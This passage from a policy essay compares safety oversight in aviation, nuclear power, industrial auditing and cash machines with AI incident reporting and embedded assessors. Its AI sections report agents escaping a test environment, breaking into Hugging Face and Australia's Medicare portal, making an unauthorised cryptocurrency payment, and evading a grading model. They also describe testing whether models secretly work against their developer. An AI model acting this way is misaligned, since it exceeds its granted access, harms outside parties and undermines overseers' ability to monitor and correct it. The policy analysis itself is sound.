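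This separation lets the NTSB criticise the regulator as well as the crew. After the TWA crash, it gave the crew's decision to descend as the probable cause but traced that decision to unclear air traffic procedures. It listed as a contributing factor that the FAA had been slow to act on a problem the agency had known about for several years. FAA officials had testified that they were unaware pilots might misunderstand the clearance, but the NTSB found that the evidence contradicted them. It made 14 recommendations to the agency. If the FAA had investigated the crash alone, it would have had little reason to publish these findings about itself.

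Some countries separate the two roles less firmly. After the near collision at Yaizu, Japanese police referred the 747's captain and two controllers to prosecutors, who charged only the controllers. The courts later convicted them. The risk of prosecution gives crews and controllers a reason to tell investigators less.

Investigators can also obtain evidence that a reporting system cannot. ASRS staff do not investigate reported events, except through the alerts, so most reports remain unverified. The crew of Flight 514 died in the crash and could not have filed a report, and investigators know that the captain had doubts about his altitude only because a recorder was running.

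### What aviation gained

In 1997 the US government and the airline industry set up the Commercial Aviation Safety Team to find the main causes of fatal accidents and agree on remedies. The team's goal, according to SKYbrary's *CAST Safety Enhancements Plan*, was to cut the risk of death by 80 per cent by 2007. According to the FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety*, the risk fell by 83 per cent between 1998 and 2008.

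The Commercial Aviation Safety Team measures risk in "full planeload equivalents". A crash that kills everyone on board counts as 1, and one that kills a quarter of them counts as 0.25. The team's *2000–2022 Fatality Risk Pareto* (2023) lists 65 accidents with a total of 13.9. *Increase Aviation Safety* (2021) records that American carriers had fewer than one death per 100 million people on board in each year from 2016 to 2020, against official targets of around six. In January 2025, however, an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people.

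It is impossible to tell how much of the improvement came from incident reports. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA (2016), credits the 83 per cent fall to the team's work "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities". Flying was getting safer anyway. The Flight Safety Foundation cites research that found the risk of dying on a scheduled flight halved every ten years over five decades. On that trend alone, American airlines would still have had half their 1998 risk in 2008. They had 17 per cent, about a third as much. But the trend is not specific to American airlines, and fatal crashes are so rare that one or two can change a decade's figures.

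*Aviation Safety: Safer Skies Initiative*, a congressional audit from 2000, found that the team's early joint work concentrated on the causes of past accidents and incidents, so even its own contribution did not come entirely from near misses.

NASA concedes that nobody can know how many accidents ASRS has prevented, but it lists changes that the reports helped bring about. ASRS was not solely responsible for some of them. NASA says that the collision-avoidance system TCAS "had ASRS beginnings", although engineers had been working on collision avoidance for twenty years before ASRS opened. AOPA partly credits ASRS for the fact that controllers state an altitude when they clear an aircraft for an approach, but the NTSB had already called for altitude restrictions in these clearances in 1975.

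The number of incident reports is a poor measure of safety. The FAA warns against using counts from the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) for trends, because some people have never heard of the system and others do not think an event is worth reporting. After staff match duplicate reports, the count is a minimum for the number of events. ASRS received 94,302 reports in 2017 and now generally receives more than 10,000 a month. The increase could mean that people are more willing to report, and it does not show that flying has become more dangerous.

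### Reporting by AI developers

Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, frontier developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state. Starting January 1, 2027, New York's RAISE Act will give them 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Both periods start when the developer learns of the incident. California defines these incidents narrowly, covering mainly deaths, injuries and events that point to a catastrophic risk.

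OpenAI also publishes incidents voluntarily. In July 2026 its agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and other incidents then came to light. On September 16, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Under the framework, any employee can flag a case, and the company's safety and alignment teams decide whether to publish it. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* reports a target of six business days for simple cases and twelve for those needing a minor investigation. Complex cases have no deadline. According to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehaviour, vows transparency* (2026), an incident need not have harmed anyone, so near misses count.

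By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that most happened in May or June and that the company took months to discover or disclose them. In one, a model made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it. In another, a model bypassed the access controls of an unnamed government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. The AI system grading that model's work did not consistently flag what it had done.

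The breach of Australia's Medicare statistics portal shows how delays can build up between an incident and the government learning of it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) bases its timeline on documents tabled in parliament. On June 19, local time, an internal OpenAI model researching medical spending hacked into the portal and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by August 12, after reviewing billions of test and training runs. On September 10, OpenAI emailed a public inbox for security tips, which staff checked the next day. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached patient records. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports OpenAI's explanation that it had spent the time "validating and investigating the facts".

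California's law probably didn't cover the breach, because nobody was hurt. If it had, OpenAI would have had to report by August 27, two weeks before it sent the email. New York's deadline would have been August 15. Neither deadline would have shortened the nearly eight weeks before OpenAI documented the breach, and both laws require a report to an American state, not to the Australian agency whose portal had the security hole.

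OpenAI's own framework did not reveal the breach either. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* notes that the company's September 16 post did not appear to mention the breach. OpenAI puts cases that affect outsiders on the "slow track", where it aims to publish a first notice as soon as possible.

The table compares these arrangements with the four principles behind ASRS.

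| Arrangement | Voluntary | Confidential | Non-punitive | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASRS | Yes | Yes | Yes, within limits | Yes, NASA receives the reports |
| California and New York laws | No | Partly, as the state knows who reported | No immunity, and fines for breaking the law | No, the state receives reports and can impose fines |
| OpenAI's framework | Yes | No, OpenAI publishes under its own name | No protection from regulators or courts | No, OpenAI chooses the cases |

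Organisations outside the AI companies provide some of the missing independence. Cai reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new breaches* that Britain's AI Security Institute disclosed unauthorised actions by agents in its own tests, including creating fake online identities. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue kept by the evaluation organisation METR, includes 24 cases from public documents but only two that companies shared anonymously. Those two are the closest equivalent to reports filed with the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS).

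AI has no established counterpart to the NTSB. Among AI incidents, the Hugging Face attack came closest to receiving an independent investigation. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, describes technical reports that two research firms published on the same day as OpenAI's. But private firms have no general legal right to a developer's evidence. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers keep activity logs, system documentation and details of the tools an agent used, and give them to investigators on request. These records could serve some of the purposes of a flight recorder if developers kept them long enough. In August, OpenAI could reconstruct the Medicare breach only because it still had the records from June.

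### Whether reporting should be compulsory

The best argument for compulsory reporting is that so few companies train the most capable models. NASA will probably hear about a confusing runway sign from other pilots even if one in ten says nothing. But if a frontier developer doesn't report an incident in its own tests, there may be no one else who knows about it.

Developers have already withheld or delayed such information. OpenAI's agents made more than 15,000 edits to a German coding wiki. According to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company did not disclose the edits because they resembled incidents it had already shared. NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes* reports that OpenAI acknowledged some incidents, including an intrusion into the software repository RubyGems, only after outsiders had reported them. Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese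 developer Moonshot AI also reported incidents months late, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. Delay hurts the victims because they can't repair a weakness they don't know about.

Supporters of voluntary reporting can reply that a legal duty to report works only if someone can tell when a company breaks it. The crew who flew too low in October 1974 knew more about their mistake than anyone else, and they described it under a promise of anonymity. The threat of a fine might have kept them quiet. A legal duty also needs a definition of what to report, and people may then report only what fits that definition. OpenAI's voluntary framework covers harmless incidents that California's law leaves out.

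Penalties could also discourage developers from looking for incidents. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching its own old records, and an Australian taskforce is now considering whether the company committed an offence. Since the reporting deadlines run from discovery, a developer that searches less will have less to report. A law could require regular searches as well as reports, but an outsider would then have to check that the searches were thorough.

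Aviation has both mandatory and voluntary reporting. Airlines must notify the NTSB of accidents, and anyone may tell NASA about a near miss. A similar system for AI would require developers to report any incident that affected people outside the company, and would protect people who voluntarily reported other incidents. The mandatory part is easier to copy. The FAA's immunity for people who file reports covers honest mistakes by individuals, and extending it to companies would excuse the party best placed to prevent the next incident. Lawmakers could protect individual engineers instead, but keeping them anonymous would be harder than it is for pilots. There are many thousands of pilots, so NASA can conceal who filed a report by deleting the name and airport. Only a few companies, and perhaps only a few people within them, could have written an account of how an unreleased model escaped its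 test environment.

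## Checks by industry peers and outside assessors

An inspector can look for problems inside a company before anything goes wrong, while an incident report depends on an insider telling outsiders what went wrong. But the people who know enough to inspect a complicated plant usually learned their trade in the same industry and may want to keep working there. American nuclear operators accepted this and have inspected each other's plants since 1980.

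### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

On March 28, 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted after equipment failed and operators made mistakes. That December, the companies that ran America's reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). INPO has no legal power over them, and only the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can order a plant to shut.

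INPO sends each plant a team of its own staff and experienced people on loan from other operators. The team examines how well the plant's workers know and do their jobs, the condition of the equipment, the procedures and the management. *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* (Taylor and Wolak, 2012) reports that INPO made more than 1,200 such visits in its first thirty years, over 16 per plant, or about one every two years.

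INPO briefs the chief executive on the results in person, with the plant's managers in the room. Once a year it also gathers all the chief executives and shows them each company's grade, from one to five, by name. One of them called this meeting "management by embarrassment" in Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the main study of INPO. The executive said that the heads of companies graded one get praise and a plaque, while the heads of those graded four or five sit through a frank discussion of their problems in front of their peers.

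INPO at first sent its full written evaluations to the whole industry, hoping to shame the weaker plants. Rees read dozens of these reports and found them so tactful that they were evasive, because the chief executives who governed INPO worried about what a blunt report might lead to. INPO then began to send each report only to the plant's owner. INPO's chief executive, James Ellis, later said that this made discussions more candid. Other companies learn a plant's grade but don't see the report, and the public sees neither.

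A poor grade also costs money. Wallace (2011), in *Creation of Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)*, notes that the rating affects a plant's insurance premium and the cover it can get. This incentive is probably weak. When private liability cover cost an average plant about $800,000 a year, its safety record could lower the premium by up to 20 per cent or raise it by up to 30 per cent, a range of $400,000. By comparison, at 2011 wholesale prices, a 1,000-megawatt reactor lost about $1.2 million in sales for each day it stood idle.

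INPO's dealings with Philadelphia Electric, which owned the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, show how much pressure it can put on a company that resists. INPO found in an evaluation that managers would not enforce standards and got little support from head office. A year later it found serious problems again. Its president wrote the chief executive a stern letter and met him privately, but the next evaluation was hardly better. INPO then formed an industry panel, which criticised senior management so harshly that the board pushed the top managers into early retirement. Their successors made the changes INPO wanted.

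Taylor and Wolak present this as INPO's success, but the regulator, the NRC, had already ordered Peach Bottom to shut in March 1987 after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The company could not sell the plant's power until it satisfied the NRC, so its board had an urgent reason to listen to the panel. The case is good evidence that peers can force out a company's managers when the regulator has closed the plant, but weaker evidence that they could do it alone.

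### Why competitors' failures mattered

Rees took his title from Walter McCarthy, the chief executive of Detroit Edison, who told his fellow executives that "each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee". Another serious accident at any plant might turn the public against every company's reactors. Each company therefore had a selfish reason to care how the worst operator in the country ran its plant. Wallace counts 100 new plants cancelled after Three Mile Island and 32 years without a new licence.

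The companies also tied themselves together financially. *Industry response to Three Mile Island*, an article in the journal of the industry's research institute, describes a plan to set up mutual insurance alongside INPO, with members paying each other's losses.

Taylor and Wolak use banking to show when the argument fails. A government can close the whole nuclear industry because a country can make electricity without reactors, but no country can do without banks, and governments rescued them after 2008. A bank that expects a rescue has less to fear from other banks' recklessness.

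The same comparison gives a reason to worry about nuclear power. When regulators set the price of electricity, a reactor's owner gained little by taking chances. Many owners now sell into wholesale markets, where the usual price in 2011 was $50 to $60 a megawatt-hour but a shortage in Texas pushed it to $3,000. With running costs of about $15 a megawatt-hour, a 1,000-megawatt reactor makes roughly $40,000 an hour at the usual price and almost $3 million an hour during such a shortage. An owner with a pump that may be faulty then has a large incentive to keep the reactor running until the price falls, and the industry's shared interest has to outweigh that incentive.

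### Whether INPO made the plants better

Wallace reports that a typical plant's capacity factor rose from 63 per cent in the 1980s to 91 per cent by 2011. Capacity factor is a plant's yearly output as a share of what it would produce by running at full power all year, so the rise is equivalent to 102 extra days at full power each year. Wallace also reports that automatic emergency shutdowns at a typical plant fell from seven a year to none.

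Wallace was a senior executive at a nuclear company and offers these figures as proof that self-regulation works, but they are weaker evidence than they look. The 1980s were INPO's first decade, so the figures don't compare plants before and after it existed. Capacity factor measures output rather than safety, and an owner can raise it for a while by running a plant that should be shut down. The shutdown figure is more closely related to safety, but "none" describes a typical plant, and some plants still had shutdowns.

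A 1996 study by David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, summarized by Taylor and Wolak, provides a better test. The risk of an unplanned outage had been falling at each plant since it opened, and it fell faster after Three Mile Island. The plants with the highest risk before the accident improved most. We would expect this pattern if an institution embarrassed the worst performers, but closer government inspection could also have produced it.

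Walker and Wellock (2010), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, written for the NRC, report that after the accident the agency decided to station two inspectors at every plant and that inspection hours had doubled by the early 1980s. Unlike INPO's visiting teams, these inspectors stayed at the plants. In 1991 the NRC made adequate maintenance programmes compulsory, over the industry's objections. It had traced more than 35 per cent of the abnormal events it reported to Congress over ten years to poor maintenance.

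*Uranium Triangle* (2022), a study of reactor licensing, offers some evidence that government scrutiny itself improves safety. Reactors that went through a longer review for their operating licence later had fewer reportable safety events, and the result held after many statistical controls. This is still only a correlation, and owners may also have learned things about their plants during a long review that had little to do with the regulator's demands.

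Electricity markets explain part of the rise in output. From the late 1990s, price-regulated utilities sold almost half of the country's 103 reactors to independent companies, which earned more when their reactors ran more. Davis and Wolfram (2012), in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, link deregulation and the accompanying mergers to a 10 per cent rise in operating performance, mainly because outages became shorter. NBER's *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency in the U.S. Nuclear Power Industry* (2011) puts the gain at 10 percentage points. By either measure, such a gain at half the reactors would add about 5 points to the national average, less than a fifth of the 28-point rise.

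It is less clear whether the sales made reactors safer. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared sold reactors with unsold ones and found that safety improved after a sale. *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* (Lei and Tsai, 2019) measured safety by unplanned emergency shutdowns, corrected several problems in the data and methods of such studies, and found much smaller and less significant effects. Neither result supports the fear that profit-seeking owners would neglect safety, though ordinary shutdowns may be a poor measure of the risk of a rare disaster.

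Operators also get better at running reactors with experience, especially when they run several of the same kind. Taylor and Wolak cite research showing that France, with standard designs and one owner for many plants, reached high efficiency much earlier than the United States. The number of American operators fell from 45 in 1995 to 25 by 2011, which let more plants share one set of procedures. But the effect of experience is hard to separate from that of INPO, whose job includes reviewing significant events and telling every operator what went wrong.

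INPO probably helped, particularly at the worst plants. Nobody can say how much of the improvement it caused, because it inspected every American nuclear plant from the start, leaving no similar group of uninspected plants for comparison.

### When the regulator relies on the industry

INPO's success made it tempting for the NRC to leave more oversight to the industry. The NRC endorses some of INPO's programmes, and Taylor and Wolak note that several commentators think the NRC defers to INPO on much of its oversight.

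The harshest critics were outside both bodies. POGO's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?*, a 1990s report by a watchdog group, counted 76 high-priority safety improvements that plants had still not made. Since 1984 the NRC had closed 33 of 62 high-priority issues without requiring any change. POGO calls these closures dismissals, but some may have followed investigations that found no remedy was needed, and the count doesn't separate the two. Its stronger evidence is from 1993, when the NRC's own inspector general reported complaints from inspectors that the agency discouraged them from finding violations.

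POGO also cites a congressional audit which found that operators identified all 16 of the significant events at nuclear plants in 1993 before the NRC did. POGO reads this as a sign of a passive regulator. It could also mean that operators look for their own faults, which is good as long as they report what they find.

In 1994, by contrast, a consultants' report for the nuclear industry's trade group called the NRC punitive and blamed it for pushing up costs.

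Employees rather than inspectors exposed the problems at the Millstone plant in Connecticut. For years, with the NRC's knowledge, the owner had moved the entire core of one reactor into its storage pool during refuelling, although the rules for older plants allowed only a third. The practice became a public scandal in 1996, after employees had complained that the company harassed people who raised safety concerns. Investigations then found hundreds of deficiencies, and the NRC required a formal vote before any of the three reactors could restart. An NRC task force judged the refuelling practice a low risk. INPO had been evaluating Millstone all along, but its reports were confidential, so outsiders could not tell whether it had noticed the problems.

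### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aircraft certification in the United States relies on the manufacturer more directly. The FAA must approve every airliner's design, but it has long been allowed to delegate much of the checking. At Boeing, a unit of company employees decided on the FAA's behalf whether many parts of a design met the rules. FAA engineers could choose to review any item themselves, and usually did so for the new or risky ones.

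The 737 MAX entered service in 2017. One crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both cases, a false reading from one sensor caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. MCAS did this by adjusting the stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

In the original design, MCAS worked only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres. It acted only on evidence from two kinds of sensor, and could move the stabiliser by no more than 0.6 degrees. In 2016, after test flights, Boeing extended it to low speeds, where it relied on a single sensor that measures the angle of the wing to the air and could move the stabiliser 2.5 degrees. If that sensor kept giving a false reading, MCAS could repeat the movement.

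The change to MCAS escaped scrutiny. Some of the FAA's test pilots knew about it, but the safety assessment Boeing had given the agency still showed the old limit, and the FAA had delegated approval of that assessment to Boeing. In March 2016 another part of the FAA agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, without knowing that the system now worked at low speed. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a 2019 panel with members from the FAA, NASA and nine aviation authorities from outside the United States, concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge whether Boeing had assessed it properly.

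The people who did the checking worked for the company whose schedule they could delay. A House committee's 2020 report cites an internal Boeing survey in which 39 per cent of respondents from the unit said they had felt undue pressure. The survey doesn't show that pressure caused this failure. Much of the failure resembles the undelivered order on the Western Railroad, since the facts existed inside the organisation but did not reach the people who needed them.

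Congress kept delegation but changed its terms in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The FAA must now approve each new member of a manufacturer's unit, and managers who interfere with the unit's work face civil penalties. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information about systems like MCAS, including later changes. The FAA must also review the assumptions behind a critical design feature, such as how quickly a pilot will react, before it delegates the feature's approval. These rules address the missing information and the pressure, but the manufacturer still pays the people who check its design.

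INPO's peer reviewers have an advantage here because they don't work for the company they review. The hostage argument also applies less well to aircraft makers. After the second 737 MAX crash, regulators grounded that model, and Airbus's planes kept flying.

### What happened when Gujarat's factories stopped choosing their auditors

It is hard to learn from history how much it matters who pays the auditor, because companies with honest auditors differ from others in many ways. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) answered this question for one industry with an experiment. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories that could pollute heavily had to commission an environmental audit every year. Each factory chose its auditor, paid the fee and could hire a different auditor the next year.

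For two years, the researchers and the state's pollution regulator changed the rules for a random half of 473 factories:

- the regulator's scheme assigned each factory an auditor at random;
- a central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover proper measurements;
- independent engineers went back to some factories and repeated the measurements;
- in the second year, auditors whose figures matched the repeat measurements earned more.

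The other factories kept the old system, and the researchers had engineers re-measure their pollution too. Auditors reported that 7 per cent of these factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but the engineers found that 59 per cent did. Suspiciously many of the auditors' readings were just under the limit.

Under the new rules, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report a factory as compliant when it was not. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and were more truthful under the new one, so the difference came from their incentives rather than from better auditors. The factories also cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of the usual spread between factories). The heaviest polluters cut most, presumably because they had the most to fear from a regulator with accurate figures.

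The factories received all the changes together, so the study can't clearly show how much each one contributed. Random assignment without repeat measurements might have produced auditors who were independent but lazy. The experiment also had an advantage that few inspectors have, because two teams could measure the same chimney's emissions and the law set a limit for them.

### METR inside Anthropic

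AI developers have used outside testers for years, mostly to evaluate finished models or comment on documents. In May 2026, for example, the nonprofit METR (2026) published a review of one section of an Anthropic risk report and expected the company to amend the public version in response. Embedded assessors, by contrast, work inside the company. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised in September to give embedded assessors access similar to that of employees.

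Anthropic moved first, announcing on October 15 in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-level access. The six METR staff have desks, company computers and roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic withholds the architecture because assessors may also work for other companies and it fears leaks. It generally tries to share details of the architecture after an internal review if an assessment needs them. Anthropic also encourages its staff to speak to the METR team as they would to colleagues.

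METR decides what to publish about risks, incidents and Anthropic's practices. Anthropic can't veto a finding but can require redactions within narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted material. Other assessors have less freedom to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest of three tiers and needs Anthropic's approval.

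Anthropic chose METR as an assessor and will pay another, the consulting firm Accenture. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Anthropic admitted in its announcement that pooled or government funding would be better. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each firm expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. An assessor investing that much has a reason to keep its first big client happy. METR has traditionally relied on donations instead of fees from developers, which leaves it freer to publish bad news, although it still needs Anthropic's permission to work inside the company.

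Anthropic compares its embedded assessors to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but concedes that the parallel is imperfect. Bank examiners work for the government and can call on its powers. Even those powers may not be enough. Taylor and Wolak recall that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had the power to object as Citigroup built up hidden risks in 2006, but did not use it.

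### OpenAI's four assessors

On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes its promise of "deep access", including unreleased models, source code, training data and conversations with researchers, according to what each assessment needs. Each assessor has a defined question:

- Apollo will send a team of six for four months to find out whether models could secretly work against the company and whether its safeguards would notice.
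- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of one kind, reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.
- Transluce will spend about six weeks checking the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

OpenAI's terms for outside assessors are much tighter than METR's at Anthropic. The blogger thezvi quotes Apollo's terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential material, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what an OpenAI employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it some other way, though Apollo can disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm it. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. It is unclear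 who pays for the four assessments, though thezvi thinks Goodfire's looks like contract work.

Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports the main complaints. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal chat. If an employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any serious conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist yet for such work, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

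Judging by Millstone, the rule about employees seems the most serious of these limits. Staff there knew about the refuelling practice, and outsiders learned of it when some employees complained. An employee who has to be introduced through the company is unlikely to say anything the company would rather keep quiet. The narrow questions are also a limit, since, as thezvi notes, none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

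Outside assessors also need time to use the access they are given. Three outside researchers, two of them from METR, spent six days on site investigating the Hugging Face attack. Mother Jones's *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the researchers had so much material to read that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered far less reliable than people. Mother Jones's publisher is suing OpenAI, but this criticism comes from the investigators' own report.

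### The Illinois audits

Anthropic and OpenAI can end these arrangements or change their terms, but Illinois will make outside checks compulsory from 2028 under an act signed in July 2026. According to Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law*, companies that train the largest models and earn more than $500 million a year must hire independent auditors every year to check whether they follow their own published safety frameworks. Each framework has to describe how the company measures catastrophic risk, what it does about that risk and how it protects its models from theft.

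National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* adds that the public will get a redacted summary, while the state's emergency management agency and attorney general will get the full report. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $3 million per violation, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the assessor | Who pays | What the assessor sees | Who controls publication |
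|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old rules | Factory | Factory | Emissions it measures itself | Report goes to the regulator |
| Gujarat, trial | Lottery | Central fund | The same, with some measurements repeated | Report goes to the regulator |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Traditionally METR's donors | Most internal systems, but not model architecture or customer data | METR, subject to narrow redactions |
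| OpenAI's four | OpenAI | Unclear | Selected models, data and staff | The assessors, with redactions and limits that vary |
| Illinois, from 2028 | Developer | Developer | Evidence that the developer follows its own framework | Public gets a redacted summary, the state gets the full report |

Under the Illinois law, companies choose and pay their auditors, as they did in the system that produced false reports in Gujarat. The law may work better, since auditors of a few famous companies have reputations to protect and the state will read their full reports. But the auditors will also judge each company against a document that the company wrote. TechNet, an industry group, told legislators that without national standards such audits would rest on "highly subjective determinations". The bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, answered that specialist firms and the large accounting firms could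 do the audits.

The state could borrow the Gujarat rules fairly cheaply. It could collect the fees itself, assign each developer an auditor from an approved list, and pay a second team to repeat part of the work. The shortage of qualified people makes random assignment difficult, because a lottery among a handful of firms may pick one that can't do the job. Repeating the work is easier. A second team can run the same test on the same saved copy of a model, or read a random sample of the same records, though it can't re-measure "catastrophic risk" as an engineer re-measures smoke. Transluce's examination of OpenAI's tests comes closest to this, although OpenAI chose Transluce and set the limits.

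Peer inspection on INPO's model looks harder to copy. American utilities mostly sold power in separate territories, so they could lend each other engineers without losing customers. An AI company that let a rival's engineers inspect its training runs would be showing them what it sells. And a government that regards AI as essential, as governments regarded banks in 2008, is unlikely to close the whole industry because one company was careless. Still, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised embedded assessors within weeks of learning what OpenAI's agents had done, which suggests each expected to suffer for the other's failures.

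## Who bears the loss when a machine errs: cash machines and AI agents

Unlike the engineers in Gujarat, who could go back to a chimney and measure its smoke again, a bank customer who finds a cash withdrawal they don't remember making has nothing to measure. The bank holds the records and employs the people who could explain them. Whether customers can rely on a cash machine therefore depends largely on who has to prove what happened, and who pays if nobody can. The US Congress settled this in 1978, nine years after the first American cash machine opened. Britain had cash machines from 1967 but no equivalent statutory rule until 2009. For AI agents that spend people's money, the question is still partly open.

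### One disputed withdrawal under two sets of rules

In the early 1990s an English police constable named Munden came home from holiday to find his bank account empty. His statement listed six cash withdrawals totalling £460 that he did not recall making. When he complained, the bank had him prosecuted for attempting to obtain money by deception.

The Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson was the defence's expert witness and described the trial in his 1994 paper *Liability and Computer Security*. The bank's technical witness had designed its system twenty years earlier and still ran it. He had looked for a fault only in the mainframe's logs, and only after the trial was under way. Programmers changed the working code as often as twice a week, and nobody had investigated another 150 to 200 disputed transactions. The court still convicted Munden, who won his appeal in 1996.

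Under Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978, an American bank would have had ten business days to investigate the same complaint, or up to 45 days if it provisionally refunded the money. If the dispute had reached court, the Act would have required the bank to show that Munden had authorised the withdrawals. The Act also normally limits the customer's share of an unauthorised loss to $50 (both provisions are in govinfo's *Consumer liability*).

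The limit on a customer's liability rises if they are slow to report a stolen card. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act* gives two examples. In both, the customer learns of the theft on Monday but does not tell the bank until Friday, two days after the deadline.

- The thief takes $100 on Tuesday and $600 on Thursday. The customer owes $50 for the first withdrawal and all of the second, which makes $650, but the law caps the total at $500.
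- The thief takes $600 on Tuesday and $100 on Thursday. The customer owes $50 plus $100, or $150.

Customers thus pay mainly for losses that a prompt telephone call would have stopped. Other carelessness, such as writing the PIN on the card, cannot increase what they owe. They lose the cap only for withdrawals made more than 60 days after the bank sends a statement showing the first unauthorized one, and only if an earlier report would have prevented those later withdrawals.

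In New York in 1980, Dorothy Judd disputed $800 of withdrawals and produced a letter from her employer to show that she had been at work, while Citibank relied on computer printouts. The judge refused to hold that a credible witness contradicted by a machine faces "an unmeetable burden of proof" (Marmarellis (1980), in *Judd v. Citibank*), and Judd won. Anderson traces the American rule to this case, but Congress had passed the Electronic Fund Transfer Act two years earlier. The judge seems not to have noticed the Act, since he wrote that he looked forward to legislation on the subject.

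### What Anderson found inside the banks

British banks told customers who complained of "phantom withdrawals" that they were lying or mistaken, or that a friend or relative had robbed them. In 1992 a group of customers sued. Anderson (2015), in *Why Cryptosystems Still Fail*, puts the claim at £2 million from 2,000 people against 13 banks. That averages £1,000 per person, too little for most people to justify paying an expert to examine a bank's computers.

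The customers' lawyers hired Anderson, who interviewed former bank employees and criminals and read the victims' statements. *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (Anderson, 1993) reported that almost all the frauds exploited ordinary blunders in how banks had set up and run their systems, although designers of cash machines had prepared for attackers with the skills of a government intelligence agency. One bank borrowed a contractor's laptop to create a secret key it shared with Visa, and nobody realised that the laptop was recording everything. The contractor later used the recording to work out the key that protected customers' PINs, though he said he did it only for fun.

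The banks' estimates of their own error rate also kept rising. In June 1992 a British minister said that errors affected at most two withdrawals a day out of three million. As the lawsuit went on, the figure rose to 1 in 250,000, then 1 in 100,000, then 1 in 34,000. Anderson guessed 1 in 10,000. Someone who withdraws cash once a week for 50 years makes 2,600 withdrawals, so at Anderson's rate about one such customer in four would experience an error.

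Denying every complaint also made it harder for banks to find the cause of disputed withdrawals. Bank staff who stole cards and PINs mostly used them near the victim's home. The banks argued that a computer fault would scatter withdrawals around the country, so they took local withdrawals as evidence that customers had been careless. Without central records of complaints, they could not see patterns that pointed to their own employees.

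### How far the comparison can be trusted

Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) argues that American banks spent less on security than European ones and suffered much less fraud, because the American banks bore the losses and so spent the money well. This is the best-known version of the argument, but its evidence is thin, as the paper gives no totals for spending or fraud.

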